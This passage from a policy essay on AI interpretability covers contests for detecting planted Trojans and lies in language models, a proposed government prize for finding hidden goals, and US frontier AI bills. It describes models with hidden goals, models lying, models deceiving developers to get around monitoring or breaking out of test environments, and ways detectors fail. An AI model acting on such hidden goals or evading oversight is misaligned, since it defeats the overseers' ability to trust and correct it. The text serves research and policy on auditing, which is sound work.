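These methods did help people understand a flaw, but both teams that found all four triggers compared the model with a clean version that had no Trojans. Nicolson's method, for instance, looked for concepts that affected the flawed model but not the clean one. An auditor looking for a goal that arose during a model's original training would have no clean version to compare it with.

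### The 2026 lie-detection contest

A more recent contest was about detecting lies told by language models. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, judging its beliefs by what it says consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. The National Deep Inference Fabric and Cadenza Labs ran the contest with support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. In one track, detectors could use the suspect model's internals, while in the other they could only converse with the suspect model and use a smaller trusted model as a judge.

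Cadenza Labs paid separate teams to create the lies for the test. Its call for proposals, *Red Team*, offered each team a $10,000 stipend, up to $2,000 of computing and another $15,000 for a finished dataset. Nine teams took part, so the test could have cost up to $243,000, nearly five times the $50,000 prize pool. Spending more on the test than on prizes is sensible, because a good test remains useful after the contest ends.

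EleutherAI, which led for most of July, published its scores on the two practice datasets, Iris and Notus. The averages across three model families were as follows.

| Detector | Uses internals? | AUROC on Iris | AUROC on Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge model | No | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' best probe | Yes | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI's conversation-only method | No | 0.97 | 0.88 |
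| EleutherAI's method with internals | Yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Access to internals added very little. The rival team SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.97 with internals and 0.95 without. Simple probes did badly outside their training data, and each of the five that EleutherAI later tested gave lies lower scores than honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

The organisers based the final ranking on ten datasets that the entrants had never seen. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner in the internals track scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. This is closer to interviewing a model than to tracing how it works. The paper's own detector, built from patterns of internal activity, would have ranked 16th of 30.

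EleutherAI suspects that the test favoured outside methods, because most of the lies concerned facts that a judge could check. It is also unclear how much a perfect lie detector would reveal about hidden goals. As Anthropic observes, a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false.

### Rewarding a score or an explanation

If methods from outside interpretability can win an interpretability contest, organisers must choose between rewarding the best score and rewarding better understanding. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tried to pay for both in its White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants receive the numbers that define a small, untrained network and must estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They can run the network on many random inputs and average the results, or calculate an estimate directly from the numbers.

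The eventual aim of the Alignment Research Center's challenge is to predict rare AI behaviour that testing might never reveal. Sampling did best in the first phase, although the organisers had said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling altogether. One entrant admits in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* to having spent most of the contest on a calculation that plain sampling beat by a factor of 4.4.

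AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced a wider and shallower network, chosen to make calculation more competitive, and banned computing that the contest's meter could not count. During the second phase, the one-person team 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that it ranked about tenth with a calculation method. Changing the task was reasonable for a research group that wanted to learn something, but a government that changed a test because it did not want the winning kind of method could expect complaints, and perhaps lawsuits.

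The score prizes also discouraged openness. One first-phase entrant found that hardly any of the 864 submissions that beat its own had a public explanation. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's review, concludes that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". The second phase offered $80,000 for the best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. Under Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the organisers use their discretion to award the contribution prize to the method that most improves understanding.

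Discretion can also let an organiser accept a useful answer when the contest's goal was badly specified. In a smaller contest, entrants had to find the rule the organiser had used to label a network's training data. According to *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, the successful team instead explained how the network worked and argued that nobody could feasibly extract the rule from it, and the organiser accepted this.

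The start-up Martian has offered $1 million in grants and prizes for interpretability, with a focus on models that write code. It judges papers by how far they could advance the field on four problems: whether methods generalise, are useful, give a complete account and work on large models. Martian wants benchmarks with known answers and comparisons with strong, simple alternatives, and counts interpretability as successful only if its tools work best. These are good criteria, but a panel has to judge how well each paper meets them, so the programme is closer to a grant competition than to a desert race.

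### What planted flaws can and cannot show

Casper and colleagues call their Trojans a basic sanity check, which seems about right. An auditing method that misses most planted goals is not yet trustworthy, but finding them all is only the easier part of the test.

Researchers sometimes fail to plant what they intended. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that models trained to lie often do not believe the opposite of what they say. A lie detector that gives such a model a low score may be right, even though the benchmark counts it as a miss. The researchers therefore built 13 models whose written reasoning confirms the hidden belief.

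Some probes do well on models checked in this way. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven models with hidden goals, compared with 0.75 for the best probe from Cooney and colleagues. This is encouraging for interpretability, but the comparison includes only lies for which the model's written reasoning reveals the goal, and an auditor could catch those by reading the reasoning. The most important cases for a safety claim are those where the reasoning reveals nothing, and researchers have trouble establishing the right answer in those cases.

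Challenges can instead use flaws that nobody planted. Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* uses models from a contest on difficult mathematics problems. Entrants must distinguish a model that solves a problem robustly from one that relies on a spurious pattern. Entries closed on 25 October 2026, and the organisers have scheduled a workshop for 11 December.

These flaws are more realistic than Trojans, but the organisers confirmed them by changing the problems and watching how the models' answers changed. The contest can therefore show whether interpretability finds natural flaws that outside tests also find, but not whether it finds the ones such tests miss.

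### A government prize for finding hidden goals

A government could specify a useful prize despite these limits. In one hypothetical design, several independent teams would prepare 300 secret models, 100 with different hidden goals and 200 without. The 200 would need just as much extra training, on harmless material, so that entrants could not succeed just by detecting which models had been altered. The teams should introduce some of the goals early in training instead of at the end, and entrants should receive neither a clean version nor a hint. Hints make a large difference. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), auditors had to identify which of two models was compromised, and effective audits of language models needed some information about the bad behaviour.

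Entrants would submit a program, and the organisers would run it with a fixed amount of computing and no internet connection. To get credit for a flawed model, the program would have to both flag the model and name its goal. People did a similar task in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, but with only one model.

The rules also need a limit on false alarms, which AUROC does not provide. Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag only 1 per cent of honest answers, and none caught even half of the lies on any model. Suppose the government wants a method that catches more than 80 per cent of planted goals and flags fewer than 5 per cent of innocent models. To show both with 95 per cent confidence, a program would have to catch at least 87 of the 100 flawed models and flag no more than 4 of the 200 innocent ones.

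A method with a true detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would pass about 83 per cent of the time. A method exactly at the two limits would pass about once in 800 attempts. But if 100 teams entered methods of that quality, the chance of at least one passing would be 12 per cent.

The winner should therefore have to pass again on new models. The K Prize, a contest for AI that fixes software, applied this idea strictly by collecting its test problems only after 616 teams had made their final submissions (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). Nobody could have trained on the answers, and the winner solved just 7.5 per cent of the problems. AIcrowd likewise decides the estimation challenge on networks that entrants have never seen.

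The government could hold back half of the prize until an outside group had repeated the result, using the winner's published code on a different family of models. It could spend part of the budget on small advance grants, as DARPA did in 2007, so that good teams without much money could compete. AuditBench's agent missed many planted behaviours, so probably nobody would pass at first. Smaller annual awards for the best score would keep people involved until someone did.

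Any method should be eligible, because a hidden goal found by conversation is as useful as one found by a probe. But the government should run a strong conversation-only auditor on the same models and publish the difference between its results and the entrants'. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* proposes scoring probes by how much they improve on monitoring without access to the model's internals. If the difference stayed close to zero, the government would have a good reason to spend less on interpretability.

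### From prize to regulation

A regulator could use the same test to license auditors, requiring them to pass it each year on a new set of models. It could also include a flawed copy of a developer's model in a routine audit without telling the auditor, much as inspectors send laboratories samples whose contents they already know. Such testing would establish an error rate for the annual audits that Illinois will require.

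Failing has more serious consequences in regulation than in a contest. Suppose again that 10 per cent of models have a hidden goal, and that an auditor catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. A clean result would reduce the risk to about 2 per cent, but more than a third of the flagged models would have no hidden goal. A failed audit should therefore lead to closer investigation before any ban. These figures assume that real hidden goals are as easy to find as planted ones.

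Contests mostly use open models, but the regulator would need legal power to obtain copies of frontier models and have other people plant flaws in them. Unlike a contest organiser, it would also have to keep paying for new flaws, because auditors and developers would learn to recognise the old ones. Running the prize first would at least show how quickly a test becomes unreliable before anyone's licence depended on it.

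### Procurement preferences and rankings

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a procurement preference that would require agencies to rank systems by interpretability. It doubts that companies' disclosures about their interpretability work would give agencies enough information to do this. It suggests that NIST could develop standard measures, though it concedes that doing so may be premature.

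The Federation wants to favour interpretable systems but describes ranking companies by their interpretability efforts, which can differ from how interpretable their systems are. A developer might employ a hundred interpretability researchers and still understand its model poorly, while a supplier of a simple model might need none. If agencies ranked effort, they would reward spending and publications.

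A better measure would be the share of planted flaws that independent auditors find in copies of the model on offer. For example, an agency might raise each bid by as much as 25 per cent, in proportion to the share of flaws the auditors missed.

| | Price | Flaws found | Added cost | Price used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $10.0 million | 6 of 20 | 17.5% | $11.75 million |
| System B | $10.8 million | 14 of 20 | 7.5% | $11.61 million |

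System B wins, although it costs $800,000 more. But if the auditors had found 12 of its flaws instead of 14, its adjusted price would have been $11.88 million and System A would have won. With only 20 flaws in the test, a difference of two could easily be due to chance, and a losing bidder would have good grounds for a challenge. Until tests are larger, agencies could set a minimum standard, such as giving outside auditors access to the model's internals, and then choose in the usual way among the systems that meet it.

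## What policy advocates propose and why they disagree

Almost none of the advocates discussed here oppose public funding for interpretability research. They disagree mainly about whether governments should impose duties on developers before anyone can reliably test a model for hidden goals. Some would wait for the science, while others expect legal duties to prompt the research needed to develop it. The main proposals in Congress would require outside testing of frontier models but mostly leave the choice of methods to regulators and auditors.

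### Two proposals for public funding

In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that the US government fund basic interpretability research, sign research agreements with AI companies and specialist groups, and favour interpretable systems when it buys AI. The Federation bases its argument on Amodei's estimate that reliable interpretability is 5 to 10 years away and a forecast that AI with human-level general abilities could arrive as early as 2027. If both are right, the government will have to choose between deploying powerful systems it does not understand and falling behind its rivals.

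Much of the memo is about adoption. The Federation quotes a national commission's 2021 warning that leaders will not adopt, and Congress will not fund, AI systems that often fail. The memo describes three benefits in detail: correcting a model's outdated facts, making it forget secrets or dangerous knowledge, and blocking prompts that get around its safeguards. It also mentions scheming and backdoors, but a research programme could deliver those three benefits without revealing whether any model has a hidden goal.

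Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) compare interpretability to biochemistry in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. They argue that drug companies succeed because they understand genes and chemistry, and that AI companies will eventually need a similar understanding of their models. They want funding, computing resources, and a working group at NIST to write standards for interpretability and control.

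Bau and colleagues complain mainly about access. In early 2025, researchers who wanted to study the internals of "reasoning" models focused on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with public parameters, because OpenAI did not let outsiders see its models' calculations. The group wants developers to open their models through a service like the National Deep Inference Fabric, without giving away the parameters. The developer could monitor outsiders' experiments and limit how much data they took away.

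A NIST standard would help outsiders check claims about frontier models, but such standards are normally voluntary. A company that ignored it would lose nothing, and the new money might then pay for more research on open models. Bau and colleagues want "uniform" transparency across the industry, which would probably require a legal duty or a condition on government contracts.

They also write that, with the right tools, "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". Experience since then gives little support for this confidence. By late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and a year later Anthropic's team also shifted towards more practical work.

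The Federation's staff cautiously welcomed the Trump administration's endorsement of interpretability research in its AI Action Plan. In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) warned that the plan would "remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines" and noted that the administration was making deep cuts to budgets and staff across the government.

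### Requiring models that people can read

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, Rudin proposes a mandate that would allow black-box models in decisions that deeply affect someone's life only when no equally accurate interpretable model is possible. The rule would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many medical decisions, with exceptions where the model is always right or people can easily check its answer.

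Rudin's argument concerns tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. One of her examples is 2HELPS2B, a model that helps neurologists predict seizures in critically ill patients. The neurologists add up points for a few features of a patient's brain recording and read the risk from a short table. Rudin reports that no black box built from the same data is more accurate. Another example is a 2018 contest on predicting loan defaults. The organisers thought an accurate interpretable model was impossible, so they told entrants to build a black box and explain it. Newer algorithms have produced models for the same data that fit on an index card and are as accurate as deep learning.

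A regulator could enforce this rule fairly easily, since it can compare two models' accuracy on the same data. Deciding who has to look for the simpler model is harder. A lender that prefers its black box has little reason to search hard, so the regulator might have to pay for the search or hold an open contest.

But the rule would barely affect frontier developers, because Rudin lists language generation among the tasks that benefit from very complex models. It might stop a bank from using a chatbot to score loan applications, which would remove a risky use of the chatbot but wouldn't help anyone understand how it works.

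In *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Grady argued that if the draft EU AI Act required every high-risk system to be interpretable, it would amount to a ban on neural networks in those uses. Grady also argued that accuracy can matter more than interpretability, as in speech recognition for emergency services, and that interpretable systems are easier to game. For example, students could learn what an essay-grading program rewards. Grady would instead require companies to explain their systems, without prescribing a method.

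Grady uses "interpretable model" to mean one simple enough to follow, such as a small decision tree. The objection therefore does not apply to a rule requiring developers to study a neural network's internals, because they could still use the network.

Rudin and Grady disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Grady accepts that interpretability is "the chief value" in decisions about bank loans. They differ on how often interpretability reduces accuracy, which experiments can settle for each use. Grady also concedes that explanation tools can give different answers and that the company chooses the tool, so explanations may be unsuitable where the company's interests conflict with those of its users. Grady says this conflict could arise with every high-risk system on the EU's list. These points are a strong argument against the duty Grady prefers.

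### An explanation rule for all advanced AI

A much broader mandate would require every advanced AI system to be explainable. It appeals to some people who want an alternative to pausing AI development. The requirement would be hardest to meet for systems that use concepts humans do not share, so developers would have a reason to build models that people can understand.

Examiners could use a separate, trusted AI to change the model's input or internal state and record how its answers change, rather than just asking the model to explain itself. Suppose a model answers no when asked whether it plans to seize power. Rewording the question would reveal little. Examiners would learn more by finding the model's internal estimate of its chance of success and raising it. If the answer then changed to yes, the model had probably been holding back only because it expected to fail.

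This would be unusually direct evidence about a hidden goal, but only if examiners could alter one belief without disturbing anything else. In AuditBench, an attempt to make models more honest led them to confess to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. Raising a model's confidence might also provoke the behaviour examiners were looking for, so they would have to contain the model.

The rule would also be hard to draft. A narrow version would leave loopholes, while a broad one could block a lot of useful software. Strict enforcement might amount to a ban on frontier models, because nobody can fully explain one. Some supporters may see that as an advantage, but a legislature that wants to slow AI development should debate that goal directly.

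### How Amodei's position changed

In April 2025, Amodei opposed requiring companies to scan their models with what he called an "AI MRI" and favoured disclosure instead. He also supported export controls on chips, because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, leaving little time to improve interpretability. He argued that if democracies had a lead of a year or two over China, they could use part of that lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027, but in December 2026 its team still did not consider its newest tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

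By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulating frontier models roughly as governments regulate aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test each model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks.

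Amodei attributes the change to the danger, not to progress in interpretability. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 lawmakers would probably have missed the most important risks because nobody knew what form they would take. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, convinced him that the risks had arrived. His old objection does not rule out the new proposal, because a law can require testing for loss of control without specifying the method.

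*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposed framework, adds that developers should publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator publish a review. It also says government and industry should make sure that evaluators have funding and enough access to frontier models. The summary does not mention interpretability.

That omission matters most for loss of control. A tester can measure fairly directly whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but whether the model would evade human control if it had the chance depends partly on its goals. METR judged Anthropic's own evidence about misalignment inadequate, and a compulsory test would face the same difficulty.

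Anthropic's lobbying has also made some observers doubt its proposals. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills then in Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. If Hashim is right, the company was asking lawmakers for less than Amodei had called for in June.

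### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combines subsidies and mandates. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISSI, then called CAISI. That is ten times the centre's present budget, although Congress would still have to provide the money.

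Under the draft, CAISI would develop "voluntary guidelines, best practices, and standards" for AI security, which in the draft includes interpretability. The White House would also run prize competitions with at least eight priorities, such as "AI interpretability and explainability," chip design, and border security. These competitions probably come from the AI Grand Challenges Act, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists among the bills folded into the draft.

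The draft's mandates concern safety more generally, and the summary lists no duty to study a model's internals. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation. In exchange, companies would get a three-year federal override of state laws on AI development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

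Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Republican and Democratic cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill's July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), each auditor would propose its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies". A Commerce Department official would license the auditor only after finding every part of its plan adequate.

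The auditor could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. It could also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. These rules avoid writing one technique into law and give auditors some reason to look for better ones. They would work less well for hidden goals, which might do no visible harm for years, so an auditor with weak methods could stay in business that long.

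The official would also have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, including minimum requirements for assessments. That is very little time to decide what counts as a good test for loss of control.

The July bill comes closest to addressing hidden goals in its definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A duty to report these incidents could give researchers confirmed cases of deception that nobody planted, which they badly need. It could also discourage developers from looking too closely, since they would only have to report what they find.

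### The proposals of December 2026

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the revised version. There are now two stronger proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Schiff had already endorsed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican.

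*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | What a developer would need for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard, but the government could block a dangerous model |
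| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | A model that meets government safety standards and that the Commerce Secretary does not block |

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions neither a duty to use interpretability nor research funding, though a short article could easily leave out such clauses. The effect of the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act on interpretability would depend largely on whether the regulator asked for evidence about a model's goals or accepted tests of its behaviour.

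Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISSI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources that go into developing them, a power that neither grants nor audits provide. In Gan's economic model, better safety research led companies to move faster, which offset part of the benefit. A limit on speed could prevent that and give interpretability more time to catch up.

### When an audit is inconclusive

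For hidden goals, the most important difference between these proposals may be who bears the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing a model without approval, while Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model if it determined, in light of an outside assessment, that the risks were unacceptable. An inconclusive test for hidden goals could therefore prevent a model's release under the MONITOR Act but not under Amodei's proposal.

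In the earlier example, an audit catches half of all hidden goals, so a clean result cuts the risk that a model has one from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. A regulator that approved only models with a risk below 2 per cent would refuse this one, and the developer would need an audit that caught at least 82 per cent of hidden goals. A regulator that could block only models more likely than not to have a hidden goal would let it go on sale. The numbers are invented, and neither proposal sets such limits.

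The approval rule gives developers a reason to pay for better audits, because a convincing clean result lets them sell the model. Under the blocking rule, a better audit has little value to developers and could find evidence that keeps their model off the market. They would therefore prefer weak auditors, so the regulator would have to check auditors' detection rates itself.

However, an approval rule could stop all new frontier models if no audit was good enough. Under commercial and political pressure, the regulator would probably accept weaker evidence instead, and the public might think approved models were safer than they were.

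### The same premise, opposite conclusions

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that the methods are immature, but they draw different conclusions. In 2025, Amodei gave this as a reason not to require interpretability. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, starts from much the same premise but calls for compulsory outside verification. It points out that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. It therefore argues that paying the government's testing centre to run the tests would not be enough, and that a market for licensed auditors would attract money and talent to the missing science.

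OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law that would include evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposed law's most important duties depend on methods that do not yet exist, so the government would have to complete some steps before it could enforce others.

The main question is what a new market for audits would reward. Car emissions rules rewarded equipment that worked, while early scrubber rules mostly rewarded cheaper compliance. A market for AI audits would probably attract talented people either way, but they would work on better detection only if it won them customers or was needed to keep their licences.

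Because interpretability methods are immature, Grady and Amodei also fear writing a bad one into law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addresses this concern by letting auditors choose the method. That makes the statute less likely to become outdated, but officials might then approve whatever auditors already sell.

### Time, trust and politics

People who expect dangerous AI within a year or two have reason to be impatient with research grants, but mandates are slow too. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in spring 2027, most of its measures would take effect in autumn 2028, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. The first AI Forge projects will probably not finish before autumn 2027, and Amodei's 2025 estimate would put reliable interpretability between 2030 and 2035. People with short timelines should therefore care more about what can start soonest,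 such as access for outside researchers, than about which approach is better in the long run.

Advocates also disagree about how far to trust companies. The Federation's proposed research agreements need companies' cooperation. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions by government. These safeguards matter more when officials can keep a product off the market and the evidence is ambiguous.

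The political feasibility of mandates has changed quickly. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements for companies when the Great American AI Act appeared in June. Hashim and colleagues report that by December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as a formal version of what the administration already does.

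Passing a law is still difficult. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one. Funding is difficult too, because Congress can pass an ambitious plan and then give it little money. An advocate might reasonably support whichever approach has a chance this year, even while thinking the other would work better.

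### Interests and purposes

Several advocates would benefit from their own proposals. Bau directs the research service that he and his colleagues want the government to fund, and McGrath is chief scientist of Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools. Another of the four, Sarah Schwettmann, is chief scientist of Transluce, which audits AI systems under contract and would presumably gain from compulsory audits. Rudin's laboratory develops the kind of model that her rule would favour. Anthropic would have to pay for tests under its framework, but it already has a large safety staff and might be able to afford the tests more easily than some rivals.

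These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they do not show that anyone is wrong. The people who know most about interpretability usually work on it, so excluding everyone with a stake would leave few experts to consult. Interests are most worrying when outsiders cannot check a claim, such as when a developer says its model's internals are too sensitive to share.

Some of the disagreement disappears once advocates say why they want explanations. Rudin wants a doctor or a defendant to be able to question a decision. Lawmakers drafting rules on catastrophic risk want to know whether a model could help kill many people or escape control. Bau and colleagues want American companies to lead the industry, and hope to extract useful knowledge that models contain and people lack.

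An advocate's purpose also affects which results count as side effects. If interpretability research makes models more capable, someone worried about a race between developers will see a harm, while Bau and colleagues would see part of the benefit they promised. Two advocates can therefore support the same grant programme and later disagree about whether it succeeded. A funder that cares about hidden goals in models should write that purpose into the grant, or it may get tools that are good for other purposes, such as editing facts and designing drugs.

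### The best case for each lever

Public funding is attractive because nobody knows which method will work. A government can support several at once, drop the ones that fail, and avoid forcing companies to use a technique that turns out to be useless. It can also pay for shared tests. The best objection is that funding alone does not give researchers access to closed models or make anyone act on their findings. Bau and colleagues' own complaint about OpenAI illustrates this, since more grants would not have let academics study a model whose owner refused access.

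The best argument for mandates starts from that refusal. The companies that own frontier models have commercial reasons to release them quickly, and some evidence about a model's goals could delay a release. Only a legal duty can reliably make every developer, including the least careful, give outsiders access and publish unwelcome results. It would also create customers for independent auditors, who now depend on the access they can negotiate.

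Opponents can reply that developers required to prove something nobody can measure will produce documents instead of knowledge. In the earlier worked example, the developer chose presentational work because the test was poor, even when the government paid most of the cost of real research. This objection is strong against a duty to prove that a model has no hidden goal. It is much weaker against a duty to give outside researchers access, because a regulator can easily check whether they were able to run their experiments.

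### Funding first and requiring later

Some proposals would gather evidence before imposing the strictest rules. The U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a federal testing programme to give lawmakers the data they need to oversee AI. Anthropic suggests policymakers could start with a lighter approach and adapt it as models become more capable and evaluators more experienced. Its summary does not specify a result that would trigger stricter rules, and without one the lighter approach could last indefinitely.

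A law could specify in advance what would trigger an audit requirement. For example, Congress might fund a prize for finding hidden goals, like the one outlined earlier. Once an auditing method had passed the prize's test on two separate sets of models, frontier developers would have a year to commission audits at least as good as that method. Until then, they would have to give outside researchers access to their models' internals and report serious deception.

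Developers would gain if the methods kept failing, so they should have no control over the test models or the scoring. Congress would also have to decide what happens if no method ever passes. Starting on a set date, perhaps three years after enactment, it could require developers without a qualifying audit to keep their most capable models out of uses where a hidden goal could do the most damage, such as running power grids or conducting AI research without close supervision. This would give developers a reason to help the research succeed without requiring them to prove something that nobody can.
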